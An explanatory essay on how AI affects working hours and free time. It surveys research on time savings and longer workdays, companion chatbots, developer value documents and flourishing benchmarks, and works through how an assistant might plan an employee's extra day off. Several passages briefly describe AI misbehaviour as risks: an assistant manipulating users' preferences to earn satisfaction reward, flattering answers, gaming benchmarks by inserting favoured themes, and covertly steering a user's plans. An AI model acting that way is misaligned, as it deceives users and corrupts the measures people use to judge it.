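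BCG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on AI, reports a still higher figure, with 42% of frontline employees who use AI regularly saving at least a full workday a week. The 9% of all workers in the survey by Lazer and colleagues corresponds to 20% of those who use AI at least monthly. BCG counted only regular users, which could explain some of the difference.

Saving time on some tasks does not necessarily make a job feel easier. In a survey described in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort.

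### Why people might work longer

In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, Harford (2026) imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who used to work ten hours a day and can now do the same work in two. If she used to earn $500 a day, she could now earn that by lunchtime and go home, but she would give up $250 for each hour she took off instead of $50. This substitution effect could easily keep her at her desk.

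But her rivals have the same tools. If they compete until the price of a program falls to a fifth of what it was, she will need ten hours to earn $500 again. Her clients will benefit from cheaper software, but she will have no more free time than before.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found some support for this in American time diaries from 2004 to 2023. They ranked occupations by how closely their tasks matched AI patents. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, weekly working time in an occupation at the 75th percentile of this ranking rose by 3.75 hours relative to one at the 25th. People in the more exposed jobs also spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling. Hours grew most where workers had little bargaining power or their employers faced strong competition.

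An effect of 3.75 hours a week is hard to believe, because it is about a tenth of a working week and the diaries end 13 months after ChatGPT appeared, when many people in these jobs had barely tried it. The Danish records would have shown a change of more than about 45 minutes a week. The Danish study compares users with non-users in the same occupations, so it could miss a change that affected everyone in an occupation. But the more exposed American jobs are presumably mostly office jobs, and office hours were also changing as the pandemic ended.

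A workplace survey reported in Wilkins (2026), *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, found that heavy AI users spent up to 90 more minutes a day at work. This is weak evidence that AI lengthens the workday, because people with too much to do have the most reason to use it.

### Who owns the saved hour

If AI lets a salaried accountant finish a report by three o'clock, the firm can fill the two hours before five with another report, because the salary covers that time. Someone on hourly pay who finishes early may lose two hours' wages. Employees keep the time only if a law, a union agreement or the employer's own policy gives it to them, as the French 35-hour laws and the company trials did.

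Few employers seem inclined to give workers the time that AI saves. Brad Bell of Cornell University said in Korn Ferry's *Whose Time Is It Anyway?* that, apart from the most enlightened leaders, firms see AI as a way to get more work done. Tim Walsh, who runs the American arm of the accounting firm KPMG, told Fortune (2026) that AI would let the business handle more volume and that he expected to employ more people.

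Nearly half of the workers in one survey cited by Korn Ferry thought they should get to keep the time AI saves, but few workers expect to. In an Ipsos poll for Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, 51% of workers thought AI at work would mostly or only benefit owners and executives, and 6% thought most of the benefits would go to workers. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone at a workplace used AI, 66% of workers said their employer now expected more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it.

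Some employees take the time AI saves them without asking. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle) describes research by the video-call company Zoom, which found that workers get back about 30 minutes a day and that some use it for errands and exercise. This free time depends on nobody noticing, so it probably can't grow into a regular day off.

Fortune also reports an economist's remark that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Both cut total hours by two-fifths, but the unemployed would lose their wages and standing, while people on a three-day week would still have a job, so how the cut is shared matters a lot for wellbeing. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggests that employers and unions try a 32-hour week with the same pay and output. This non-binding proposal would turn AI's time savings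 into shorter hours by agreement.

### Chatbots as a way to spend free time

AI also takes up free time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites 2024 surveys in which 34% of Americans had used generative AI outside work and 26% of those with jobs had used it at work. More recently, OpenAI reported that 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work.

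Blank and colleagues studied browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They used each household's 2021 browsing to predict how useful ChatGPT would be to it, then compared households with higher and lower predictions. They did this because households that took up ChatGPT might also have changed in other ways. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the share of browsing time spent on leisure by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive tasks such as research and job hunting did not change. In their view, ChatGPT made the productive tasks quicker and people spent the saved time on leisure.

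This has two problems. If people spent as long as before on productive tasks, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the data leave out, such as watching television or using a phone. The estimate is also very sensitive to small differences between households. Households whose predicted benefit was one standard deviation higher were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, so the method multiplies any difference in their leisure browsing by about 40. A difference of 0.75 points would be enough to produce an estimate of 30. That could happen just because some of these households had many students in 2021 who later graduated and had less studying to do.

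AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, are a more direct replacement for time with people. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used one at least once, and about half used them regularly.

Researchers know little about the long-term effects of chatbot use. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas, a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, published in 2025, about 1,000 people used a chatbot every day. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation and let people choose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Everyone in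 the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether people would have been better off without one. Asking a random half of heavy users to stop for two months would be a better test, if enough of them complied.

### What developers say their systems are for

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the constitution for its AI assistant Claude, describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the deeper goals behind a person's request, respect their right to make decisions about their own life, and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion. Anthropic also hopes that, if the economic benefits of AI are widely shared, people will have more freedom to learn, create, see those they love and take part in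 their communities.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more weight on the user's own aims. It tells models to help people on their own terms and not to steer them towards the model's own agenda. OpenAI has since added guidance that its models should support people's real-world relationships and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence. The two companies agree more than their wording suggests, since both want their models to respect people's choices and both make some kind of exception for loneliness.

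These documents describe what the companies intend, but the way a company makes money can give it a reason to act differently. A business that sells subscriptions or advertising gains when people spend their free evenings talking to its product.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an activity doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better, and that people find meaning mostly in relationships rather than in economic labour. He mentions enjoying video games, swimming and talking to friends, none of which earns him money. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he accepts that society will have to break the link between economic value and self-worth, and might handle this badly.

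The trial evidence fits the point about relationships, since time with friends was the clearest gain for German recipients. But swimming probably adds more to the life of someone with a respected job than to the life of someone who has just lost one. Amodei takes this problem more seriously in his second essay than in his first.

### Preferences, norms or flourishing

Developers usually train an assistant by asking people to compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, then adjusting the model to give more answers like the chosen ones. This treats a person's choice in the moment as a measure of what is good for them, and it has the same weakness as judging working hours by what people accept. Someone may prefer a flattering answer and wish a week later that they had heard something else.

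An assistant may also change what people want. If it is rewarded whenever its user is satisfied, it could earn that reward by helping the user, or by gradually getting the user to want things that are easy to provide. It would score well on satisfaction even if it left its users like the resigned families of Marienthal.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should aim at something other than satisfying people's preferences. They said preferences leave out the reasons behind people's choices, and people's values often can't be ranked on a single scale. They proposed that an AI system follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would agree to. A good financial adviser follows such norms, for example by disclosing commissions and putting the client's interests ahead of the firm's.

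This would work well for roles that already have good norms. It is harder for an assistant that helps people plan their lives, because nobody has had quite that role before. Agreed norms can also preserve a society's prejudices. In a country where most people think a job is necessary for dignity, an assistant that followed the general view might treat free time as a problem.

Others want AI systems to aim directly at human flourishing. This gives an assistant a reason to take a user's bad choices into account, but it requires the developer to decide what counts as a good life. One compromise is to let people choose their own idea of flourishing from the many that religions and philosophies offer, and have the assistant help them live by it. But someone who has never thought about the question would still need a default.

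### What flourishing benchmarks measure

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, published in 2025 by researchers working with the technology company Gloo, tests models with 1,229 questions across seven areas, including relationships, health, finances, character, meaning and faith. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one weak area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 35 in the seventh would have an average of about 74 but a geometric mean of 71. The best of the 28 models in the first round, all now out of date, scored 72 out of 100.

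The results of this benchmark depend heavily on which areas it covers. A model that handles questions about faith badly loses points even if its user is an atheist who will never ask one. Whether volunteering counts as part of character would also affect which plans for a free day look good.

HumanAgencyBench, also from 2025, tests whether assistants leave people in charge. Its six measures include whether a model asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating people's values and leaves important decisions to the user. Models showed low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between them.

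Both benchmarks score what a model writes, usually using another AI model as the judge, but neither tracks whether users' lives improve. A model could learn to mention friendship and purpose in every answer and score well, even if its users ignored the advice or found it irritating.

### Ten free hours

Suppose Helen, a 45-year-old office administrator, moves from a 40-hour week to a 30-hour week on full pay. She asks an AI assistant to plan her ten extra free hours and says she would like to catch up on television and tidy the house.

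If Helen had no assistant and divided the time as the Swedish public employees did after a similar cut in working hours, she would spend about three hours on the house, five on leisure and personal care, and two on sleep.

**If the assistant obeys**, it will schedule the cleaning for Friday morning and list some series to watch in the afternoon. Helen would probably get most of the measured benefits of a shorter week from this plan, since the Swedish and British employees mostly spent their time in similarly ordinary ways and still felt better. But an obedient assistant would give the same plan to someone who had not spoken to a friend for a month, and would never learn about the isolation.

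**If the assistant nudges her**, it might add dinner with friends on Thursdays and two hours at a food bank. This may work, because many people volunteer only when somebody asks them. If people used ten extra hours a week in the same proportions as the German comparison group, they would volunteer for about ten more minutes. If an assistant's suggestion led one user in ten to volunteer for two hours a week, the average would rise by another 12 minutes.

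However, nobody has shown that volunteering would make Helen happier, and the German trial could not show that seeing friends caused recipients' gains. Her evenings may already be full of people, or she may be looking after her mother, and a friend who suggested the food bank would know this. An assistant used by hundreds of millions of people would also push them all in the same direction, so a mistaken idea of the good life would do far more damage than one friend's bad advice. The danger is greater if the assistant hides what it is doing, for example by leaving television out of the plan without telling her.

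**If the assistant asks**, it could find out what Helen has been missing and how tired she is. She might reply that she used to sing in a choir, worries about her mother, and mostly wants to rest. A sensible plan would then leave the first few weeks nearly empty, let her keep watching television, book one choir rehearsal and a regular lunch with her mother, and check after six weeks whether she was enjoying it.

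People's stated goals are not always reliable either. Few of the British employees who wanted more time to volunteer seem to have started, and Helen may name the choir because it sounds better than television. Asking her again later would help, since by then she would know what a free Friday is like. Questions also steer people to some extent, because an assistant that asks about choirs but never about video games suggests an answer. Some users who only want a list of programmes will find any question annoying.

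Developers could compare these approaches by randomly assigning consenting users with a new day off to an assistant that does what they ask, one that openly suggests social activities, or one that asks about their goals. They could then collect time diaries and wellbeing surveys for six months. Small differences in the results would suggest that developers should worry less about which approach to take and more about whether people get the day off at all.

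The objection to paternalism is strongest when an assistant overrides a clear wish on a matter that mainly affects the user. If Helen had asked only for a list of series, a lecture about community would be disrespectful. But she asked for a plan, and people who ask for a plan usually invite some judgement about what would be good for them. Giving her only what she mentioned could be neglectful, as it would be for a doctor to answer only the question a patient asked.

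For most people, the best approach seems to be to ask one or two questions and then make an open suggestion that is easy to refuse. Helen can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few seconds, and a good one may lead her to rejoin the choir. If she declines, the assistant should drop the subject unless something serious changes, for example if she mentions that she no longer sees anyone. It should be especially careful about suggesting more time with itself, because that is the only use of her ten hours that its developer profits from.
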